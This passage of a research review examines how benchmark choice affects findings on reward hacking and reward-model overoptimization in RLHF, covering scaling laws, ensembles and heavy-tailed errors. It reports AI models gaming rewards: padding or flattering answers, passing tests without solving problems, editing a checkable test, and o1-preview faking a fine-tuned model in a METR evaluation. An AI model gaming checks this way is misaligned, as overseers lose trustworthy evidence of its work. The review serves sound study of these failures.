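# How the Choice of Benchmark Task Shapes Conclusions About Reward Hacking

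## Reward hacking, overoptimization and what a benchmark task contributes

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of racing. Language models also hack rewards. They write longer or more flattering answers because the score happens to favour them, or write programs that pass the tests without solving the problem.

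Most experiments on reward hacking in language models use a handful of tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, chatting helpfully, answering questions and writing code. Differences between these tasks could themselves produce a result. For example, a summary capped at 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) has much less room to grow than a chat reply. A finding from one task may therefore apply to reward hacking in general, or it may be a task artifact, meaning a result that some feature of the task or its setup produces and that does not recur elsewhere. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the task affects the experiment, which depends on the training method.

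### How a model learns from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between outputs. It suits goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents it as one part of current training practice, alongside newer methods in which a program checks the answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the classic recipe, which they used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

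RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model only continues text, so labelers write examples of good responses and the developers train the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. Researchers call the result the SFT model or the reference model, and all later stages start from it.

Next, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and people say which they prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers two summaries at a time. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

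The developers then train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number r for a prompt and a response. The link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. The loss is large when the model ranks a pair incorrectly and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

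The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the labeler demonstrations. A raw score from one task's reward model therefore has no meaning on another task, but a difference within one task corresponds to a predicted win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's output to another's. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this relationship to convert reward into Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo.

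The last step optimizes against the reward model, usually in one of two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model under training, called the policy, writes a response; the reward model scores it; and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is normally not the bare score but

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

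where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, and β the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve some trust.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The reference model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. This still amounts to sampling from a new policy, which favours responses that the reward model scores highly.

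### Proxy reward, gold reward and KL divergence

PPO and best-of-n maximize a proxy reward, which is an imperfect measure of what people want. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) contains a very simple example built on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Some questions include a hint. The proxy reward is 1 when the model's letter matches the hinted answer, and the true reward is 1 when the letter matches the correct answer. When the hint is wrong, no answer can earn both rewards, so anyone can count how often the model chose the hinted answer and how often it chose the correct one.

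Chat and summarization tasks have no answer key. Researchers can pay people to judge the optimized outputs, which is expensive, or replace them with a fixed and usually larger reward model, called a gold reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this set-up for language models. The gold model labels the training pairs, smaller proxy models learn from those labels, and the gold model also scores the result. "Gold" refers to the model's role in the experiment, not to the quality of its judgments.

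To compare amounts of optimization, researchers measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses y that the new policy generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-n a short formula gives the divergence without any measurement:

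KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and under this density E[log u] equals −1/n.

With n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. With n = 1,000 it gives 5.9, and with n = 60,000, the largest sample Gao and colleagues drew, it gives 10.0. Because of the logarithm, going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about four nats. The chosen response is typically about 6 times as probable under best-of-16 as under the reference model, about 370 times under best-of-1,000 and about 22,000 times under best-of-60,000.

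Stiennon and colleagues printed the formula in a footnote, and later papers treated it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, and Mroueh (2024) derives the same bound differently in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The derivation above assumes that no two draws coincide. That assumption fails in Beirami and colleagues' example of a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely, one better than the other. The true divergence there never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit.

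Whether this matters depends on the task. If no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For a paragraph of free text, δ is tiny. If it is one in a trillion, the error for n = 1,000 is about two millionths of a nat. For a single-letter answer to a four-option question, with all letters equally likely at the start, the divergence cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.4 nats, and the formula is already wrong at n = 16. A plot of reward against KL that is sound for essays can therefore mislead on a short-answer task.

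### Three things that go by the name

Researchers use "reward hacking" for at least three different observations. In the first, which this report calls overoptimization, the proxy reward keeps rising under optimization while the true quality it stands for stalls or drops. In the second, a model exploits a spurious feature, which is a property of the output, such as length, that raises the score without being what people wanted. In the third, task gaming, a model cheats on the task stated in the prompt.

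*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for distinguishing task gaming from exploiting a misspecified reward. Identifying the second requires knowing the model, the reward it was trained on and the true reward, while task gaming is visible in a transcript regardless of the training. The post counts both a decline in quality and the use of a spurious feature as exploitation of the reward, but these can also occur separately.

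Gao and colleagues found overoptimization but neither of the others. The gold score rises and then falls as optimization proceeds. Their evidence consists of scores, so it shows the decline but does not identify any feature of the text that caused it. The prompts are ordinary requests with no stated test to cheat on.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe a model that exploited a spurious feature, length, without a measured fall in quality. When they trained it to answer open-ended questions, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. A panel of prompted language models still preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time, though Singhal and colleagues concede that the panel may itself favor longer answers.

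The LessWrong post cites a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an example of task gaming alone. METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour. After some failed attempts, the model rewrote the script to copy the existing reference model and add random noise to its weights, so that the copy looked fine-tuned. The model plainly cheated, but the test doesn't show whether any training reward favoured such a trick, and the post notes that models can pick up task gaming in other ways, such as from documents about reward hacking.

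The three can also coincide, as in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a number puzzle in which the model is rewarded for passing a test that it can edit.

Studies also differ in what they count as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), cites a formal definition by Skalse and co-workers under which reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the *expected* true reward. *Countdown-Code* applies the term to any single attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Suppose training raises a model's rate of real solutions from 40% to 60%, while 10% of its attempts pass by trickery. *Countdown-Code* would count that 10% as reward hacking, but under the Skalse definition there is none, because the average true reward rose.

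### What a task fixes

Choosing a benchmark task settles four parts of the experiment, often without anyone treating them as choices.

Every prompt in the Reddit task asks for a summary. InstructGPT's prompts, which came largely from users of OpenAI's interface, were more varied. Some piece of writing was requested in 46% of them, while 12% were open questions, 11% were brainstorming and only 4% were summarization. A flaw in the reward that shows up only in summaries would therefore affect every prompt in the Reddit task but only about one in 24 of InstructGPT's.

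Rewards learned from "preferences" can come from quite different sources. Stiennon and colleagues coached their labelers closely, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and agreement with the researchers was about 63%. These crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, so a policy that learns from such data to invent links is correctly optimizing the reward it was given.

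Rewards computed by a program look safer, though how much safer is disputed. *Countdown-Code* treats mathematics with answer-matching as nearly free of loopholes, since a matching answer is almost the whole objective. Wang and colleagues object that such a check ignores how the model reached the answer, so it gives the same reward to a derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The disagreement is about whether sound reasoning is part of the goal, which a task's designers may never have specified.

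Tasks also differ in how much they let outputs change. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on judgements of quality. InstructGPT could write up to 1,000 tokens. If a reward model favours long answers, a policy has little room to exploit that in the first set-up.

The evaluator judges afterwards whether the outputs improved, and its criteria can differ from those behind the reward even when the same people do both jobs. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when ranking training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Part of any gap between reward and evaluation on that task comes from the change of instructions.

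The table lists the tasks that recur in this literature. The rows for Reddit summaries, Anthropic's dialogues and InstructGPT follow the original papers, and those for WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD follow the versions that Singhal and colleagues used. The reward and evaluator for the remaining four tasks vary between studies, so those entries give common choices.

| Task | Prompts | Source of reward | Room for outputs to change | Evaluator |
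|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Reddit posts to summarize | Reward model from 64,832 human comparisons | Very little: summaries under 48 tokens | Human labelers, against reference summaries |
| Anthropic helpfulness dialogues | Open-ended requests over several turns | Reward model from crowdworkers' choice between two replies at each turn | Large: free-form replies | Crowdworkers, as Elo scores |
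| InstructGPT prompts | Mixed requests from users and labelers | Reward model from labelers' rankings on 33,000 prompts | Large: up to 1,000 tokens | Labelers, on prompts from new customers |
| AlpacaFarm | General instructions to an assistant | Reward model from simulated or human preferences | Large: free-form replies | Prompted language models that imitate human annotators |
| WebGPT | Open questions that need a long answer | Reward model from 19,600 human-labelled examples | Large: answers in the data average 169 tokens | AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators |
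| Stack Exchange | Technical questions | Reward model from 100,000 answer pairs, ordered by upvotes | Large: average 236 tokens | AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators |
| RLCD | Multi-turn conversations | Reward model from 40,000 machine-made pairs | Moderate: average 45 tokens | AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators |
| XSum with an entailment reward | News articles to summarize | A model's estimate that the article supports the summary | Very little: about one sentence | Another model, or people |
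| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions on long passages | The answer key, or a reward model | Small for the choice, large for any argument in its favour | The answer key, or human readers |
| APPS | Programming problems in plain English | Program tests, or a reward model | Large: any program that runs | Held-out tests, or human reviewers |

Two experiments with the same task name can still differ in the source of the reward and in the evaluator. RLCD takes its opening instructions from Anthropic's dialogues but discards the crowdworkers' choices. Instead, a language model writes two replies, one with an added instruction to be unhelpful, and the other counts as preferred. Gao and colleagues worked in the InstructGPT setting but used a gold reward model in place of the people Ouyang and colleagues had used, so the two papers share a kind of prompt but differ in both reward source and evaluator.

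## Simulated experiments with a gold reward model

Quality changes only slightly from one level of optimization to the next, so human judges would have to make many comparisons to trace an overoptimization curve. A gold reward model makes tracing the curve practical because it can score every response at every level. Gao and colleagues established this method in 2022, and later researchers repeated it with other prompts, other gold models and noisier labels.

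### The original experiment on InstructGPT prompts

Gao and colleagues took the prompts and the gold model from InstructGPT. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on labelers' rankings. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues reserved a tenth for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

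The labels contain no noise. If the gold model gives one response 0.51 and the other 0.50, the first is always labeled as better, whereas human labelers would often disagree about such a pair. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier, so they kept the fixed labels.

They ran PPO without a KL penalty in nearly all experiments. In their tests, adding the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. The policy stopped moving sooner, but the gold score still depended only on how far it had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

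### Two formulas and where they peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The gain R in gold score, measured in standard deviations of that score, followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α governs the initial climb, and β governs how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they later sampled up to n = 60,000.

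Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) At twice that distance, the gold score is back to where it started. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β·exp(α/β − 1).

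The number of samples at which the gold reward peaks under best-of-n sampling is very sensitive to the coefficients α and β. For large n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so the peak is near n = exp(1 + α²/(4β²)). For example, two hypothetical tasks might both have α = 1, with β = 0.2 on task A and β = 0.4 on task B.

| n | d | Gain on task A | Gain on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
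| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 (peak) |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

A study that stops at n = 64 finds overoptimization on task B but not on task A, even though both tasks follow the same law. Gold reward on task A peaks at about 1,400 samples, by which point task B has lost all its gains. A finding of no overoptimization therefore depends partly on how many samples the researchers used.

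With reinforcement learning the peak can move even further. If α/β rises from 2.5 to 3, the best-of-n peak shifts from 1.6 to 2.3 nats, while the reinforcement learning peak shifts from 20 to 55 nats. The two methods have different coefficients, so these numbers illustrate how sensitive each peak is to α/β and do not compare the methods. A training run of fixed length could easily pass the peak on one task and end well before it on another.

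KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. In the experiments, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. Other researchers later applied the reinforcement-learning formula to training methods that have no separate reward model.

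### What changed the coefficients, and a possible artifact

Gao and colleagues varied the models and the amount of data but kept the task fixed. Larger proxies led to less overoptimization. For best-of-n, the coefficients α and β both changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all the proxies, and β fell as they grew.

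A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a better position. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was also almost the same. This is counterintuitive, because a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The comparison covers only two policy sizes.

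Training proxies on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though the coefficients varied less regularly with the number of comparisons than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

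Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data than smaller ones to pass this threshold. A footnote adds that this contradicts other internal OpenAI findings and may be "an artifact of this particular setup". The footnote does not describe the conflicting experiments, so it is unclear whether the prompts, the gold model or something else caused the difference. It does show that at least one of the paper's results did not recur when the same organization used a different setup.

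The paper's evidence from a second task is also in a footnote, which reports "visually similar results" on WebGPT's open questions without showing the curves. Gao and colleagues put testing in other environments first on their list of future work.

### AlpacaFarm, noisy labels and ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment from public models and data. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaFarm. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. Human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of comparisons, so the team ran each experiment both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped.

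They mainly wanted to study a remedy, so they trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds and combined the scores using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty λ times the variance. Suppose four proxies give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and with λ = 0.5 the penalized score is 1. A response that all five proxies score at 2.5 would lose to this one under the mean but beat it under the other two rules. Those two rules are more conservative because they discount a response that only one proxy scores highly.

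Under best-of-n, with up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with either conservative rule, but they did see it with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

The benefit of ensembles looks larger when reported as a gain in gold score than as a win rate. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final best-of-n gold score by up to about 75%. The responses they selected had a higher gold score than those selected with a single proxy about 58% of the time. Both figures rely on the gold model's scores, and ensembles did less well in later experiments with human preference data.

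An appendix to the paper may matter more than the remedy for the question of task artifacts. Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score, and took this as a sign that overoptimization is general. But for best-of-n they used noisy labels, because overoptimization was hard to observe without them, whereas Gao and colleagues had seen it clearly with clean labels. The two experiments differ in prompts, models and number of samples, so nobody can attribute the different results to the prompts alone. Perhaps the gold score on AlpacaFarm would have peaked beyond 12,500 samples.

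Chance differences between reward models also complicate the comparison. The five 44-million-parameter proxies differed only in random seed, yet the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Researchers who train only one reward model per task could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the task.

### Arena prompts and the amount of preference data

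*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined the irregular trend with data size. Its prompts came from Arena, a public service where people compare chatbots' answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Aouad and colleagues then ran best-of-n with each proxy on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n up to 8,192.

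Their law is that the gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The argument treats each response's gold reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, so even perfect use of the data can do no better than picking the best of those 2M. A separate argument shows that a policy limited to a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies, so with little data, extra optimization adds no gain, however carefully one trains the proxy.

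The formula describes the best gain attainable, so it levels off where Gao and colleagues' formula declines. It also suggests stopping optimization when K reaches a limit that grows in step with log M, beyond which a policy risks optimizing the proxy's errors.

The parameter p, the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt, represents how far comparisons carry over between prompts. A comparison between two pancake recipes, for example, is little help with a question about tax law. Only about 2pM of the compared responses are useful for any one prompt, so the limit becomes σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limit is 5.2σ, and optimization is worthwhile up to about 13 nats. With p = 0.01, the limit is 4.2σ, and the worthwhile amount falls to about 9 nats. The formula thus implies that, with the same amount of data, overoptimization should begin earlier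 on a varied set of prompts than on a uniform one like the Reddit summaries. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure and do not estimate it for any real task.

The fit is good, but it is only weak evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance and plain log M explained 99.0%. The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons; when scaled to meet at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. With about a third of the labels reversed, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, but statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Gains from more data are slow and roughly logarithmic. The results firmly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained at most about 57% and 80% of the variance, respectively.

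Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts, although the parameter p suggests that the difference could matter.

They also did not train a policy. Besides best-of-n, they tried only reweighting the same sampled responses, which imitates the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work. About a third of the Arena prompts concern coding, 8% mathematics and 7% creative writing, while more than half have no topic label. The appendix reports these counts but does not break down gains by topic. The most varied prompts in these simulations therefore produced only one average curve, and the separate curves for code and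 for stories could be quite different.

### Task properties that should matter in theory

Gao and colleagues begin with noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. The average gold score of responses with proxy score s is then

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If noise makes up 20% of the variance in proxy scores, each extra proxy point brings 0.8 gold points. If it makes up half, each point brings 0.5. This is regressional Goodhart, one of several versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This effect slows the rise in gold score but never reverses it, so something else must cause the peak.

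Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the policy toward outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may reward length even where it no longer helps. On this reading, noise in a task's preferences should mostly lower α, and a task that lets outputs differ more from the training data should mostly raise β.

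The AlpacaFarm results don't fit this division neatly. Flipping a quarter of the labels made the decline easier to see, which independent noise in the score could not do. Noisy labels probably also produce a worse reward model, which makes larger mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. Agreement between labelers measures only the noise in a task's labels, which is different from the noise in the resulting proxy.

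#### Rare, extreme errors

The size of the rarest errors may matter more than the average error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true value plus error. Errors are light-tailed if their probability shrinks at least exponentially with their size, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly. The paper proves that when errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while being no better than it.

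To see why, suppose one response in a million has an error above 1,000 points. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is less than 0.1 nats. A KL penalty would therefore do little to discourage it. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, responses with errors that large would be so rare that giving them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without bound.

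Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model, and found distributions mostly close to normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. These results suggest light tails, but they are for the scores rather than the errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the true value. The texts were random tokens or continuations of five random tokens, so it remains open whether the tails differ between summaries, stories and code.

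For some tasks, the reward cannot have heavy tails in this sense because it is bounded, as with a program test that returns pass or fail. A model can still cheat on the test, but it cannot earn an enormous reward from one rare output.

The training method also matters. Best-of-n with 1,000 samples rarely includes a response that occurs once in a million draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of rewards, including some with heavy tails, the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n, which rules out the severe form of the problem.

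Kwa and colleagues concede that the independence assumption behind their reassuring result probably fails in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) considers a case where large errors tend to accompany low true value. Optimization then lowers true value, at a rate that depends on both the tail of the error distribution and how error and value are linked. A task where the most persuasive answers are usually wrong would be worse than one where persuasiveness and accuracy are unrelated, even if the errors were equally large.

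Prompts within one task can also differ. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the upper tail of the proxy score separately for each of 500 AlpacaFarm prompts and found wide variation. In the paper's analysis, choosing the top-scoring response works well where high scores are rare and badly where they are common. This suggests that a single curve for AlpacaFarm averages over prompts that call for different amounts of caution. The estimates do not test the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, because the scores run from 0 to 1 and a "heavy" tail here means that many responses score near the maximum.

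#### The shape of the curve and the cost of proxy errors

Even the familiar growth of reward with the square root of KL depends on how a task's rewards are distributed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the exact reward gain of the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength λ. The gain equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences between the starting and optimized policies in each direction. If rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, both divergences equal σ²/(2λ²), and the gain is σ√(2·KL). With other distributions, the gain can grow with KL at a different rate.

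Real gold scores depart from normality. Aouad and colleagues plotted 8,192 scores for each of four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed toward low scores, the creative-writing prompt's most of all. Four prompts are too few to establish a difference between tasks, but they show one way a task could change the form of the law as well as its coefficients.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also work out how a proxy's errors affect the policy. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/λ), up to a common factor. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, that response gets an extra factor of exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 148 at λ = 0.2. The same reward model can therefore look harmless on a task where training used a strong penalty and badly flawed on one where it used a weak penalty.

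Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a theorem about when averaging reward models helps. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy one would get from the average of all reward models that the training procedure could produce. Independent mistakes cancel, and the difference in gold reward between the two policies shrinks like one over the square root of the number of models. The ensemble recovers the ideal policy if that average equals the gold reward, but adding models will not remove a mistake that all of them tend to make. The researchers ran no experiments on reward hacking or ensembles, and their theorem covers the mean, not the conservative rules that worked best on AlpacaFarm.

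The theorem suggests why a simulation might make ensembles look more effective than they are. Human labelers have habits, such as rewarding a confident tone, and every proxy trained on their choices can learn to do the same. In a simulation, whatever the gold model rewards is correct by definition, so a proxy that learns to reward the same things makes no mistake.

### Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy

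The same difficulty affects every experiment of this design. Let H be the value people would give a response on reflection. The gold score is H + S, where S is the gold model's error, and the proxy score is H + S + E, where E is the proxy's error relative to the gold model. The experiment compares the two scores, so S cancels out and only E remains. If a policy produces responses with higher S, both scores go up and the experiment records an improvement.

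The appendix of Gao and colleagues' paper contains what looks like a small example of this. One prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", the usual answer, with a gold score of 0.48 and a proxy score of 0.23. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability, with a gold score of 0.55 and a proxy score of 0.95. Both models scored the worse answer higher, so the change counts as progress in the experiment. Scores on single questions are noisy, and one riddle can't show how common such errors are. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work, and warn that correlated errors among reward models might prevent the results from applying to real settings.

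A recent simulation shows how hard such errors are to exclude. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write stories. The gold model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on Reddit votes, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The proxies were smaller Qwen3 models that compared two stories and named the better one, either at once or after writing out some reasoning. The proxies that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but policies trained with the proxies that answered at once reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

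Like the winning judges, the gold model answers at once and belongs to the same model family, so it may favor the same kinds of stories. Raychev and colleagues raised this possibility and checked a sample of stories with a much larger judge, which preferred those from the answer-at-once side in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. That judge was also a Qwen3 model, so even a clear result would have left some doubt.

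High gold ratings also did not reflect a defect that anyone reading twenty of the stories would notice immediately. In one of the winning combinations, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The gold model compares two stories written for the same prompt, so it cannot detect repetition across prompts.

The effect of policy size also looks different on this task. With reasoning judges, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked after about 130 training steps and one with 4 billion after about 320, whereas both of Gao and colleagues' policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The results need not conflict, since training steps and KL divergence are different measures, but the earlier finding does not justify assuming that larger policies overoptimize no faster than smaller ones.

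Researchers do not need a gold model for tasks with an answer key. Hsu and colleagues tested three policies and four proxy reward models on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and on the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, using a rule to check each final answer. As n grew to 1,024, accuracy under best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gold model error cannot explain the fall, because these experiments used no gold model. AlpacaFarm's open-ended instructions have no answer key, so for those the researchers used a reward model as the true reward.

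## One training method run on several tasks

The simulated experiments varied the models, the labels and the amount of data, but most of them used a single set of prompts. Holding the training method fixed and changing the task shows the task's effect more directly. Few researchers have done this, and those who did built on two older results, one about summaries and one about dialogue.

### Early results on summaries and dialogue

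Stiennon and colleagues tested how strongly they could optimize against their reward model before its scores became useless. They used PPO to train a series of policies on the Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty, against an early 1.3-billion-parameter version of the reward model. Labelers then compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and the gap grew until higher rewards corresponded to worse summaries.

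The policy that produced the overoptimized summaries printed in the paper was optimized much further than the policies behind the main results. Its KL divergence from its starting point was 250, compared with 14 to 18 for the others.

The task was to write summaries under 48 tokens, so increasing length is unlikely to explain the decline. The reward model was biased toward longer summaries, though. When labelers edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

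In a second experiment, Stiennon and colleagues kept the Reddit posts and changed the reward. They used best-of-n sampling to optimize either a reward model or ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. With ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level. The point where overoptimization begins therefore depends at least partly on the reward.

Bai and colleagues studied dialogue. To avoid collecting human comparisons throughout training, they split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward during training, and the other only evaluated the policy. They used policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward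 scored the policy higher on average.

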